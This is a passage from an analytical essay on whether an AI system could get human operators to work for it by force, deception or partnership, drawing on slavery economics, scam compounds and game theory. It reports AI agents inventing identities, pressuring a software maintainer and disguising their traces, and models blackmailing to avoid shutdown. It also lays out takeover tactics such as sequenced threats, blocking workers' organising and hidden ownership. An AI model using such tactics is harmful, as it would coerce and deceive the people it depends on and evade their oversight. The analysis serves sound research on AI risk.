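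Slavery is therefore profitable only at intermediate population levels. Domar's hypothesis already implied the upper limit, because crowding lowers free workers' wages. Lagerlöf added the lower limit, which explains why hunter-gatherers, who had the scarcest labor, seldom kept slaves. In a database of more than a thousand human societies, slavery is most common among those that farmed with metal tools but without plows, and less common among both hunter-gatherers and societies with plows.

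Evidence from within regions is weaker. *The Roads To and From Serfdom* (Lagerlöf 2002), an earlier version of the paper, found that more thinly populated American states held a larger share of their people as slaves, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Climate was a much clearer predictor. Fenske found the reverse pattern in precolonial Africa, where slavery occurred in the most densely populated places. That fits the lower limit if most of the continent was too thinly populated for slavery to be profitable. But denser places also had better farmland and probably stronger rulers, which could explain the pattern instead.

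The lower limit would give scarce specialists little protection. In Lagerlöf's model, guards and workers come from the same small population, but an AI system that needed 50 lithography engineers could hire their guards from among billions of people whose labor it did not otherwise need. The guards might still disobey, but the system would lose almost nothing by keeping them from other work.

Lagerlöf also assumed, following Fenoaltea, that industrial work takes more guards per slave. Without this assumption, his model would predict that industry brings slavery back, because better technology raises what each captive produces. The assumption fits history, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect guarding to stay expensive. If cameras let one guard watch a hundred people, slavery in the last row of the table would yield about 98 instead of 80, which is more than free labor would yield.

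An elite could also do without guards. Lagerlöf notes that if landowners could agree to pay free workers only subsistence wages, those workers would be slaves whom nobody had to guard. He rules this out because the landowners in his model compete for labor. A single AI system that controlled every job would have no competitors, so it could pay subsistence wages without needing an agreement.

### Guarding the Soviet camps

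At the start of 1953 the Soviet Union held about 2.5 million people in labor camps and colonies, with roughly one armed guard for every ten prisoners. Guarding was unpopular work in remote places, and the camps were often short of guards. Many camps let trusted prisoners walk to work without an escort, relying on the Arctic to discourage escape. From 1950 most camps paid wages, because guards could keep prisoners at a site but couldn't get much work out of them. Even so, many camps could not cover their costs.

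Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security services, told his colleagues that only about 221,000 of the prisoners in Soviet camps were especially dangerous. The government freed some 1.2 million and halted more than 20 large construction projects, many of which used prison labor. The change of ruler explains the camp closures better than the cost of guards, which had been high for years. Stalin had also wanted the camps to isolate supposed enemies and develop regions where few people would move voluntarily. A coercer with motives besides profit can keep forcing people to work long after it stops being profitable.

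### Where the force could come from

An AI system, or a person commanding one, could get enforcers from existing states and firms, hire or ally with other groups, or use machines.

States have already dealt with the guard problem. Their police and soldiers draw salaries and mostly believe they serve a lawful authority, so few need threatening. Blattman points out on his blog that whoever controls a state can also make a worker's life miserable after she leaves, whereas a rebel group or a small firm cannot. Such an organization has to convince its workers that it will hunt them down if they run, or persuade them to share its aims.

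Private employers nevertheless force many people to work. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labor on any given day in 2021. States imposed about 3.9 million of those cases, and private employers and individuals imposed the rest. The most common method in private employment was to withhold wages, so that a worker who left would lose months of pay. Withholding wages requires no guards, but it works much better on a migrant farmhand than on an engineer with savings.

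In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, how AI systems that had escaped human control might gain power over people. Shulman said one way was to bargain. Countries that had fallen behind in AI might give such systems land, workers and protection in return for advanced technology. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that each would fear a rival accepting first, and that the AI could promise good treatment, perhaps sincerely, and would need few resources to provide it. He compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where local enemies of the Aztecs did most of the fighting and gradually came under Spanish rule themselves.

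In such an alliance, the enforcers would serve for their own reasons, so the AI would not have to threaten them. But they would have to trust it to keep the bargain once it no longer needed them, and the fate of the Spaniards' allies is a good reason to doubt that it would. Shulman acknowledged problems of trust and suggested that it would help if the AI handed over technology whose benefits the ally could check immediately. He added that an AI able to make its allies stronger would need fewer of them.

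Armed robots could do the enforcing without being paid or persuaded, and states are likely to have them first. But an AI system that still depended on human operators would also need them to keep the robots powered, repaired and supplied with spare parts. Operators could refuse that work too, at least until other machines could do it.

### Why some armed groups beat their recruits and others pay them

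Rebel groups are the closest human parallel to a coercer without a state. *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (Beber and Blattman, 2013) models a rebel leader who chooses whom to recruit and whether to motivate them with rewards or punishments. As in the Acemoglu–Wolitzky model, the leader cannot directly see how much effort recruits make. Whether recruits stay depends on what they believe about their chances of escaping and about life outside the group.

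Blattman explains that if hurting people were as great a burden on the leader as rewarding them, the leader would always do better to reward able adults. Coercion becomes attractive when punishing people does little harm to the leader, for example because the group has no civilian supporters to lose and its foreign backers don't care about human rights. Even then, it works best on recruits who are easy to mislead or indoctrinate, or who would struggle to escape. Leaders therefore often coerce children, although children usually make worse fighters.

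Beber and Blattman checked these ideas against the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a Ugandan rebel group that abducted tens of thousands of young people. They surveyed 1,360 people from the region, about half of them former abductees. Raiding parties had seized people almost at random, so differences between older and younger abductees probably reflect how the group treated them and how they responded, rather than who was taken. Only 5% of the male abductees said they had ever received a material reward. Those abducted at ages 11 to 13 stayed about a year on average, and those abducted at 24 to 26 stayed four and a half months. Older abductees were more likely to have planned their escape and to have known where they were when they fled.

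The LRA got its guards by making abductees punish one another. More than half of the former abductees said that abductees often or sometimes had to beat or kill new arrivals. The group forced some abductees to attack their own relatives, partly to make the abductees believe they could never go home. When the government offered an amnesty, the LRA's leader, Joseph Kony, banned radios and kept the offer secret even from his officers.

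Yet about 82% of abductees eventually got away and survived. Excluding releases, 61% of departures happened when someone slipped away at night or while looking for food. Terror and lies kept children captive for months in unfamiliar country, but adults for much less time. Grid engineers and chip technicians resemble the adults, so a coercer without a state would have trouble keeping them this way unless it also controlled the places they might run to.

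### Forced work in the scam compounds

Criminal groups in southeast Asia now force people to do digital work on a large scale. They lure recruits with advertisements for well-paid jobs, confine them in guarded compounds, and make them defraud strangers online. A February 2026 report by the UN's human rights office cites credible estimates that at least 300,000 people are in these operations (Global Issues, *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres*, 2026). About three-quarters of the compounds are in the Mekong region. By July the UN's migration agency was warning of a dramatic increase in trafficking, with victims from more than 80 countries (Farge, *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centers is surging*, 2026). Not everyone in the compounds is there by force, since some people knew they were taking illegal work.

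These groups get help from state officials. In the UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026), survivors say that police threatened them and extorted money from them, and that border officials helped recruiters. Some workers also help hold the others captive. The Irish Times' *Inside the billion-dollar scam factories ensnaring Africans abroad* (2026) describes how a friend offered Jalil Muyeke, a Ugandan mattress salesman, a marketing job in Thailand. The friend turned out to be an interpreter for the bosses of a compound in Myanmar.

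Muyeke's job was to pose as a woman on dating apps and get the phone numbers of lonely older men. He handed the numbers to his bosses and then, when he could, secretly warned the men. His bosses didn't know about the warnings, but they saw that his contacts produced no money and beat him for it. A chip technician who quietly leaves a fault in place has a more believable excuse, because machines break for many reasons other than sabotage.

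Getting out is difficult. AP's *Lured into an online scam network* describes a Ghanaian man in Cambodia who learned that his freedom would cost $6,000 and endured a month of beatings until police raided the compound in January 2026. The raid was part of a national campaign that followed international pressure. AP reports that an estimated 100,000 people had been working in Cambodian compounds, in dormitories they could not leave, and that the campaign put tens of thousands of them on the streets. So many people left so quickly because the state had stopped tolerating the compounds, which escape and resistance had never emptied.

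The scam workers had almost no leverage. The work needs a phone, a script and reasonable English, so a boss could replace anyone who refused. Operators directed by earpiece might fare similarly if they were easy to replace and the local police were on the employer's side.

### Why a few people can stop everything

A refusal hurts the employer more when it stops more work, takes effect sooner and leaves fewer people who could step in. If 100 of 10,000 cable haulers refuse to work, the employer loses perhaps 1% of its hauling and hires replacements the next day. If the only four people who can repair a machine refuse, everything that depends on it eventually stops. Four people who know one another can also agree on a plan far more easily than 10,000 strangers.

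Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal gave workers this kind of power. Coal moved from mines to cities along a few railways and canals, so miners, railwaymen and dockers could halt an economy by acting together. Oil weakened them because it needed fewer workers and flowed through pipelines.

Workers' leverage also depends on reserves. In the winter of 1973–74, action by British miners pushed the government into limiting most businesses to three days of electricity a week, and the government then lost an election. When the miners struck again in 1984, a different government had spent years stockpiling coal at power stations. Many miners in Nottinghamshire also kept working, and the strike failed after a year.

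The workers who are hardest to replace may also be the ones whose strike would take longest to stop an AI system. If chip-factory technicians stopped work, the AI's growth would halt, but most chips already in data centers would keep working for several years. A strike by grid controllers could have an effect within hours, but an employer might replace them more quickly than the technicians. When President Reagan fired about 11,000 American air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who had not joined the strike kept much of the traffic moving. Grid controllers would also have reason to hesitate because cutting power to a data center might cut it to a hospital too.

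Being few also makes workers easier to coerce. Four irreplaceable repairers are easy to find and need hardly any guards. Being hard to replace gives workers bargaining power, but it also makes them worth capturing.

Spreading the work across many places makes it harder to capture. Suppose an AI system needs 20 sites in different countries and has a 95% chance of holding each one by force. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of holding all 20 is only about 36%. This supports Heninger's reply that an AI would have to win the cooperation of all the relevant people. But if workers at 17 of the sites would keep working for ordinary pay, the AI has to hold only three by force, and its chance rises to about 86%. The AI's odds also improve as machines take over the work at more of the sites.

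Patel asked Shulman whether complex supply chains would make such systems easy to disrupt. Shulman thought they would help a little early on, mainly because large data centers are easy to identify, but much less if people kept the supply chain running without realizing that the AI had turned against them. He saw the main benefit of a concentrated supply chain as letting governments regulate AI beforehand.

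### Threatening people one at a time

This leverage depends on operators refusing together. Suppose a coercer faces 100 operators and can punish only five. If everyone refuses, each has a one-in-twenty chance of being punished, but an operator who refuses alone is certain to be punished. An operator who cannot find out what the others will do may reasonably give in, even if all 100 would rather refuse.

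The coercer can do better still by publishing a list and promising to punish the first five people on it who refuse. The five at the top know they would be punished, so they comply. The next five can work this out and see that they would then be punished if they refused, so they comply too. The same reasoning applies to everyone further down the list, so the threat of five punishments is enough to control 100 people, and the coercer doesn't have to punish anyone.

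This works even if the operators can talk to each other. It fails if the people at the top are willing to suffer for the rest, or if the others can credibly promise to look after them and their families. Unions have long kept strike funds for this purpose. Real people are also braver and less calculating than the example assumes. A coercer that had to carry out its first threats would also reveal how few it could carry out.

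Coercers often try harder to stop people from organizing than to stop them from complaining. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts likely to prompt collective action. An AI system that carried the operators' messages could easily block attempts to organize, and could also lie to each operator about what the others had decided. Workers who took all their instructions through an earpiece might never learn who else was refusing.

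Soviet political prisoners lived among informers, which made any plan dangerous to discuss. In the early 1950s prisoners in several camps began killing the informers, and the authorities then knew much less about what went on in the barracks. In 1953 thousands of prisoners stopped work at the Arctic mining centers of Norilsk and Vorkuta. Some of the Norilsk organizers had arrived only months before, after the authorities broke up a group of troublemakers in Kazakhstan by sending more than a thousand of them north. Vorkuta's coal supplied Leningrad, and Moscow sent officials to negotiate instead of just ordering the guards to fire. The officials offered shorter hours and more letters home. Troops later ended both strikes by force and killed dozens of people, but the government abolished the special camps for political prisoners the following year.

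## Work obtained by deception and persuasion

Operators can refuse together only if they know there is something to refuse. An employer that misleads them doesn't need to break strikes or pay guards, as long as they keep believing it. It may also get the careful work that threats tend to spoil, because a technician who thinks well of her employer has no reason to keep quiet about a cracked part. Deception may therefore benefit an employer most in the jobs that are hardest to force people to do.

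### What a false belief is worth

A threat relaxes the participation constraint by making refusal worse for the worker, while deception changes only what she believes about the job, her alternatives or her employer. A technician who wrongly thinks that nobody else is hiring will accept the same wage as one who has no other options.

The Acemoglu–Wolitzky model has no lies in it, but adding one takes only a small change. Take the technician from earlier who thinks her data center serves hospitals. Suppose that she values each success at s on top of her wage, because of the patients she believes it helps, and that nobody threatens her for refusing the job. Her incentive and participation constraints become

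w + s + p = c′(a)

a(w + s) − (1 − a)p − c(a) ≥ ū

Solving for the wage as before gives

w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − s

The imagined good now replaces the threat, g, and each unit of it lowers the wage by one unit. In the running example, suppose a false story costs the employer as much to maintain as a threat of the same size. The employer then gets the same effort, pays the same wage and makes the same profit as with threats. The punishment for failure falls from 1.11 to 0.52 because the technician now has her own reason to succeed. She believes she is as well off as if she had refused, but she is 0.34 worse off.

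If the data center did serve hospitals, she would lose nothing under the same contract, because the good she works for would be real. An employer can therefore save on wages honestly if its workers share its aims, and has to lie only if those aims would put them off.

### Four ways to get work without threats

An AI system could hide that it is the employer. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property, so that everything would officially belong to people. Staff at such a site would have ordinary contracts with an ordinary company, earn a wage and be free to quit, so the job would look to them just like partnership. As with the technician who thinks she serves hospitals, the test is whether they would still agree if they knew the truth. Some would, since many people never ask who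 owns the firm they work for.

The employer could also be open about itself but misstate what the work is for. Karnofsky imagines unwitting workers helping to manufacture robots with a hidden way for AI systems to take control of them. This could pass for partnership just as easily, but most of those workers would presumably stop if they knew. Ordinary secrecy is different because the worker agrees to it. An engineer at a defense company may not know what her component does, but she knows she hasn't been told and accepted the job on those terms.

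Creating dependence differs from deception because the worker may have no false beliefs. Suppose an AI system supplies a mining town with free medicine until the local clinic closes, and then supplies it only to people who work in the mine. The miners understand their situation, but their alternatives to working in the mine have become worse. Asking whether they would agree to the work if informed doesn't help, because they need the medicine and would agree anyway. We have to ask instead whether the town would have accepted the free medicine at the start if it had known the plan. If it would have refused, the AI system got the work by manipulation. If the AI system announced the plan at the start, the town made a bad bargain but was not manipulated.

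Finally, an AI system could win people's loyalty. Karnofsky's list of recruiting methods includes genuine promises, in which AI systems tell people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better than other people. If the promise is true and the helpers know everything else that matters to them, this is partnership, even if it is bad for everyone else.

Loyalty also makes the test less reliable, because a skilled enough persuader could tell a worker the whole truth and still talk her into anything. A stricter test would give her time away from the employer and someone to argue the other side. If her agreement faded once she stopped talking to the employer, it was poor evidence of consent.

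### How well AI persuades, and for how long

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how strongly AI persuades people and how quickly the effect fades. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

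The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. They beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. They beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. The gap narrowed but did not close when the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them.

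The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, so the advantage seems to come from volume. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for a restricted one. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were hardly any better at noticing when their partner had made things up. An employer could therefore use a false story to persuade workers.

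In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the comparison group, while talking to fundraisers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

The effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the charity experiment received another pound about four and a half months after the first, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

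This suggests that an AI system might be better at recruiting operators than at keeping them. Signing a contract takes one decision, but a grid controller has to keep turning up for years, and nothing in these experiments resembles that. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and stood to lose at most a pound. Their human persuaders were strangers, whereas an operator with doubts could talk to her husband or an old colleague, who might be far more convincing. But an AI employer could talk to its workers every day. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last, and list this as a question for later work.

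### Agents that put pressure on people

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an attempt to manipulate someone who had not agreed to take part in any study. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran AI agents through a computer security challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

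In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

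The conditions were unusual in that AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but thinks that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

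The agent sought one approval and offered nothing in return, so the incident is weak evidence about whether an AI system could keep someone working under a false story. It is better evidence about the people such a story has to fool. Maintainers know what suspicious code looks like because they review code, and an expert operator would be similarly well placed to notice when an explanation did not fit her equipment.

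Blackmail is a threat and so counts as coercion, but tests of it also show whether AI systems will exploit what they learn about people. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers, working inside a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released later that year, has blackmailed anyone in these tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper from outside Anthropic, repeated the scenario with several vendors' models, which refused, hedged or broke off their answers.

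Those results do not settle how the models would behave elsewhere. The scenario is now well known, and *Narration-of-Thought* recommends harder, less public ones. Anthropic found that training on close copies of a test can reduce blackmail without improving behavior more broadly, so it moved to training that explains the reasons for behaving well. It also concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal signs that it recognized a test. In all these tests, the blackmail was for a single concession, and no model tried to get months of labor out of the engineer.

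In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a model came closer to getting a person to do work for it. Claude Opus 4.5 was an assistant at a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result. Managers told it to drop its objections, and the system blocked its messages to outsiders. It then turned to a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her job. It gave her documents she would not have found herself, kept her informed about the outsiders who were relying on the result, promised to help her however it could, and drafted the question that she eventually posted. It also warned her of the risks and told her that she did not have to do anything.

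Much of this passes the test of informed agreement, because within the story the evidence was real and the researcher knew whom she was dealing with. The steady pressure on someone who was already frightened is more doubtful. Another AI system played the researcher, so the case shows what a model may try but not how a real employee would respond. Lynch and colleagues were also searching for bad behavior and had no reliable way to count how often this kind occurred.

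### AI agents that hire people

An AI system no longer needs a human ally to hire someone for a small job. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 listings publicly visible on one day that month. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart.

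The jobs included delivering an object at an exact time, photographing a place, and phoning an organization and sending the answers straight to a computer program. The median pay was $25. The site labeled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a human had hired them. They also saw the task but not its purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that someone who takes such a job could unknowingly become an accessory to fraud.

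That combines a hidden employer with an unstated purpose, and people still applied. The median listing drew 29 applications. Some applicants may not care who is paying and would have applied even if they had known. But a worker who cannot find out has given only limited consent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, lists informed consent to AI clients as a question researchers still have to study.

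The site is much weaker evidence that AI systems can get work done through people. A job posted through software does not prove that an AI system acted on its own, since a person can use the same channels. Requesters had filled fewer than 1% of the 12,049 places on offer. One of the researchers completed a small task as part of an application, but nobody accepted the application or paid for the work. Some listings were for skilled jobs, such as $90 for a detailed design of a robot's casing, but those were single commissions. An employer with this record of paying would struggle to keep a chip-factory technician for a month. The review also calls for the findings to be repeated on other platforms before anyone generalizes from them.

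The Blaze's *AI bots are hiring humans now. Next stop* (2026), an opinion piece, asks whether people hired by AI bots will become slaves by choice. Poorly paid errands that anyone can turn down are not slavery or even coercion. The piece's complaint that nobody is accountable when such a job goes wrong is stronger.

### The people who already build for AI

An AI system might not need to force or trick anyone. In the book extract *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) imagines an AI of only middling intelligence plotting to turn people into servants. It decides to have them build power plants, make chips and mine rare earths while believing it was their own idea. Stock then observes that people are already doing all of this, enthusiastically and at a low price.

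He is right that people are already building data centers, and this greatly reduces how much coercion or deception an AI system would need. But the plot is a thought experiment, and the construction is no evidence for it. People build data centers because companies pay them to and customers buy the results, and they would do the same if no AI system wanted anything. To show that this is manipulation, somebody would have to find that an AI system was hiding something that would make the builders stop if they knew.

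Willing, paid work may simply be partnership. An engineer who designs AI chips knows what they are for, earns a good salary and can leave for another company. But her agreement is with the company, not with an AI system. If an AI system secretly took control of the company, her salary and duties might not change. She would then be in the same position as the staff of a site that an AI system secretly owns.

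Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes describes how this could go wrong on a large scale. People would do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. The systems would mostly behave well while they waited for a chance to take over. No one would have to lie to any particular engineer, but her work would still fail the test, because she would presumably stop if she knew what the systems were waiting for. Karnofsky assumes that the systems are hostile to explore what would follow, so his scenario, like Stock's, is not evidence that AI systems have hidden aims.

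Willingly serving an AI might not help people for long either. Stock imagines an AI that waits a hundred years, until robots can do everything, and then lets humanity collapse. In his story, people enthusiastically build and train the robots that make them unnecessary. He does not expect this to happen.

### Why a false story is hard to keep up

An AI system would have one advantage over a human swindler because it could record everything it told each worker and check every new statement against that record. But its story would also have to agree with events the system doesn't control. Workers compare what they have been told, shipments arrive with the wrong labels, and someone may wonder why a supposed chain of hospitals needs so much electricity.

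Deception quickly becomes harder to maintain as the number of workers grows. Suppose each worker has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of finding out the truth and telling everyone. With 50 workers, the secret has a 95% chance of lasting the year. With 1,000 workers the chance is 37%, and with 10,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. This calculation treats the workers as independent, so it overstates the employer's chances if one person's suspicion makes the others look harder. Fooling the tens of millions of people who sustain AI systems today would be hopeless, unless most of them would keep working even if they knew the truth. Fooling the last 50 specialists might be fairly easy for a year, but the chance of the secret lasting ten years is 61%.

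Discovery does more harm to an employer that deceives workers than to one that threatens them, because a threat works only if the worker knows about it, while a lie stops working once she finds out. She can then leave, warn her colleagues, and disbelieve the next offer even if it is honest. Employers that can also use force have less to fear from discovery, which is why scam compounds can lure people with false job offers and then lock them in. An AI system acting alone can't lock anyone in, and exposure might also bring in the authorities. After the incident with the maintainer, AISI and the code-hosting company GitHub removed what the agents had left on the site and notified the people the agents had contacted.

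Deceived workers also pursue the wrong goal. Suppose the data center loses half its power and the technician must choose what to keep running. She believes that she works for hospitals, so she will protect the machines that seem to hold patient records and shut down the ones the AI system cares about most. Her skill and goodwill make the mistake worse, because she will carry it out quickly and well. The AI system could order her to do the opposite, but an order that makes no sense for a hospital gives her a reason to ask questions.

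How much deception harms an operator's work depends on the job. A technician can repair a cooling pump well while mistaken about who owns the computers, because the repair is the same either way. Deception does more harm when operators have to set priorities, plan new capacity or improvise in an emergency, because they then need to know what the work is for. An AI system could make those decisions itself and leave the repairs to people, provided it could decide well enough without the operators' advice.

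## Whether repeated dealings would favor partnership

The best case for partnership starts with the help that informed, willing operators can give. An operator who knows she works for an AI system, and has agreed to it, can make decisions that a deceived operator would get wrong. She can also tell the system things it did not know to ask about, such as a cheaper way to cool a server hall. A system that needed people for years would benefit from this help repeatedly, and could lose most of it the first time it broke its word.

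### What operators volunteer

No contract can list every problem a chip factory will have, so the factory depends on somebody choosing to deal with the unexpected ones. A free worker who shares in the gains has a reason to do so. She also has a reason to learn the machines well, which a coerced worker may lack.

A car factory in Fremont, California, suggests how large the difference can be. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of strikes and absenteeism. Two years later it reopened as NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota, with mostly the same workers. The new managers promised to avoid layoffs, and when sales slumped in 1988 they trained idle workers instead of laying them off. The management scholar Paul Adler reported in 1993 that by the end of 1986 productivity was more than twice that of the old plant, and that workers later proposed thousands of improvements a year.

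Toyota also brought its own way of organizing production, so nobody can say how much the promise contributed. But without it, workers would probably have had little reason to offer labor-saving ideas that could put them out of work. An AI employer that was building robots to replace its operators would struggle to make the same promise.

### Reciprocity and the choice of partners

Game theorists usually study repeated dealings through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who meet only once have no selfish reason to cooperate, but repeated meetings allow reciprocity, where each player's future cooperation depends on how the other behaves now.

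The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of the repeated game around 1980. The simplest entry, tit-for-tat, won both. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod concluded that successful strategies never defect first, retaliate, forgive, and are easy to understand. Technicians could use tit-for-tat with an AI employer by slowing down for a week whenever it paid them late and then returning to normal. The main weakness of tit-for-tat is that one accidental defection can start a long series of retaliations. In a data center, the AI might mistake a pump failure for a deliberate slowdown, or the technicians might think the AI had broken a promise when a bank had made an error.

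Reciprocity matters less when a cheated partner can leave. The biologists Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed in 1994 that many animals trade in "biological markets", where they choose among possible partners and supply and demand determine the terms. Cleaner fish, for example, eat parasites off larger fish but would rather eat the healthy mucus. Redouan Bshary found that cleaners give priority to visitors that can swim to another cleaning station, and make local fish wait. The locals cannot leave, so they chase a cleaner that bites them.

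Operators with several possible employers could leave an AI system that cheated them. Those who depend on one system would have to rely on making cheating unpleasant for it.

### When keeping faith pays

Whether an AI system gains by staying in partnership with its human operators depends on three payoffs. Suppose it gets b a year from partnership, after paying them. If it betrays them, for example by taking a year's work and locking the doors instead of paying, it gets d that year. Nobody works for it willingly again, so in each later year it gets k from coerced labor, after paying for the coercion.

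Two more numbers describe how much the future counts. δ (delta) is the weight the AI puts on next year compared with this one, and s is the chance that it will still need people next year. Assume that once the need ends, the AI is equally well off whether or not it kept faith. Partnership is then worth

b + δsb + (δs)²b + … = b/(1 − δs)

and betrayal is worth

d + δsk/(1 − δs)

Multiplying both by 1 − δs shows that the AI gains nothing by betrayal if

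b ≥ (1 − δs)d + δsk

The right side is a weighted average of what betrayal yields at once and what it yields later, with more weight on the later part as δs rises. If b is 10, d is 16 and k is 6, δs must be at least 0.6. The table uses these numbers with δ at 0.95.

| Chance (s) that the need lasts another year | Expected years of need, including this one | Value of keeping faith | Value of betrayal |
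|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 69 | 51 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 30 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 19 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 12 | 17 |

An AI that expects to need people for ten years loses a lot by betraying them, while one that expects to need them for two years gains slightly.

In this example, the AI's patience protects operators only because coerced labor is worth less to it than partnership. If k and d are both greater than b, betrayal gives the AI more than partnership does, both immediately and in every later year, so no amount of patience gives it a reason to cooperate. Anything that makes coerced work more productive or easier to enforce raises k, including cameras, tests that check a repair, and laws that stop workers from leaving.

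Generous terms for operators can have the same effect, because they reduce b. When δs is 0.9, the AI stays in the partnership as long as b is at least 7, so the operators could ask for 3 more a year. If they asked for 5 more, b would fall to 5 and the AI would do better by forcing them. Operators who can be coerced therefore have to leave the AI enough to make partnership worthwhile, and the easier they are to coerce, the more they have to leave. Domar's landowners had little reason to keep dealing on honest terms, because they lost nearly everything to wages when peasants were free.

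Patience can also favor coercion. An AI system acting alone would first have to spend heavily on guards and equipment and risk discovery, so it might get only 4 in the year of the betrayal. If coerced labor then yielded 12 a year, partnership would hold only if δs were at most 0.75. An AI might therefore set up a system of forced labor if it expected to need people for decades, but not if it expected to need them only briefly.

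### When the need has an end date

Progress in robotics lowers s, so the table oversimplifies by holding it constant, although a constant gives a rough idea of the present. Cotra's view that self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years corresponds to an s of about 0.93 if the chance is the same every year. That is high enough to favor partnership in the first example. But the chance presumably rises as robots take over more jobs, and an AI that cooperated this year might have no reason to in six years.

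Operators can see this too, which makes the partnership fragile well before the robots arrive. Suppose everyone knows that the AI will stop needing people after five years. In the fifth year it has no future cooperation to lose, so it takes 16 instead of 10. The operators expect this and refuse to cooperate that year, so the AI will get only the 6 it can obtain by force, however it behaved before. It therefore has no reason to cooperate in the fourth year either. The operators expect that as well, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in the third year, the second and the first.

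*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that cooperation becomes possible again when the players cannot tell how long the game will last. Nobody knows when AI systems will become self-sufficient, which should help. But an uncertain date is not enough if everyone is sure that the end will eventually look close. Suppose s is certain to fall below the level that supports partnership by some particular year and stay there. The operators will refuse from that year on, and the case for partnership unravels backward as before, even though AI systems might need the operators for much longer.

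People do not reason this far ahead. In an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986), students played a series of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Most learned to cooperate until near the end of each game, but as they gained experience they began defecting a little earlier. Partnership could likewise survive for years after the theory predicts its collapse. An AI system that reasoned further ahead than the students might end it sooner.

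Operators who notice the problem would have good reason to make demands early, while the AI still has a great deal to lose if they refuse to work. They could decline to build the robots that will replace them, or to let cameras record how they work, unless they receive something lasting in return. Waiting is risky because the AI would probably know better than they do how well the robots were performing, and would have a reason to understate it. If the operators could not check, they might refuse too soon and lose a partnership that had years left. An AI that wanted to keep working with people could therefore benefit from letting them watch the robots' tests.

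### A lasting bargain can still be unfair

Repeated dealings may keep both sides cooperating without giving them equal shares. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can impose an unequal split through her own moves alone.

In the standard version of the game, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores nothing. Press and Dyson describe a strategy that guarantees its user three times as much of the gain above 1 as her opponent gets. Her next move depends only on the last round:

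- If both cooperated, she cooperates with probability 11/13.
- If only she cooperated, she cooperates with probability 1/2.
- If only he cooperated, she cooperates with probability 7/26.
- If both defected, she defects.

Whatever he does, the long-run average scores satisfy

her score − 1 = 3 × (his score − 1)

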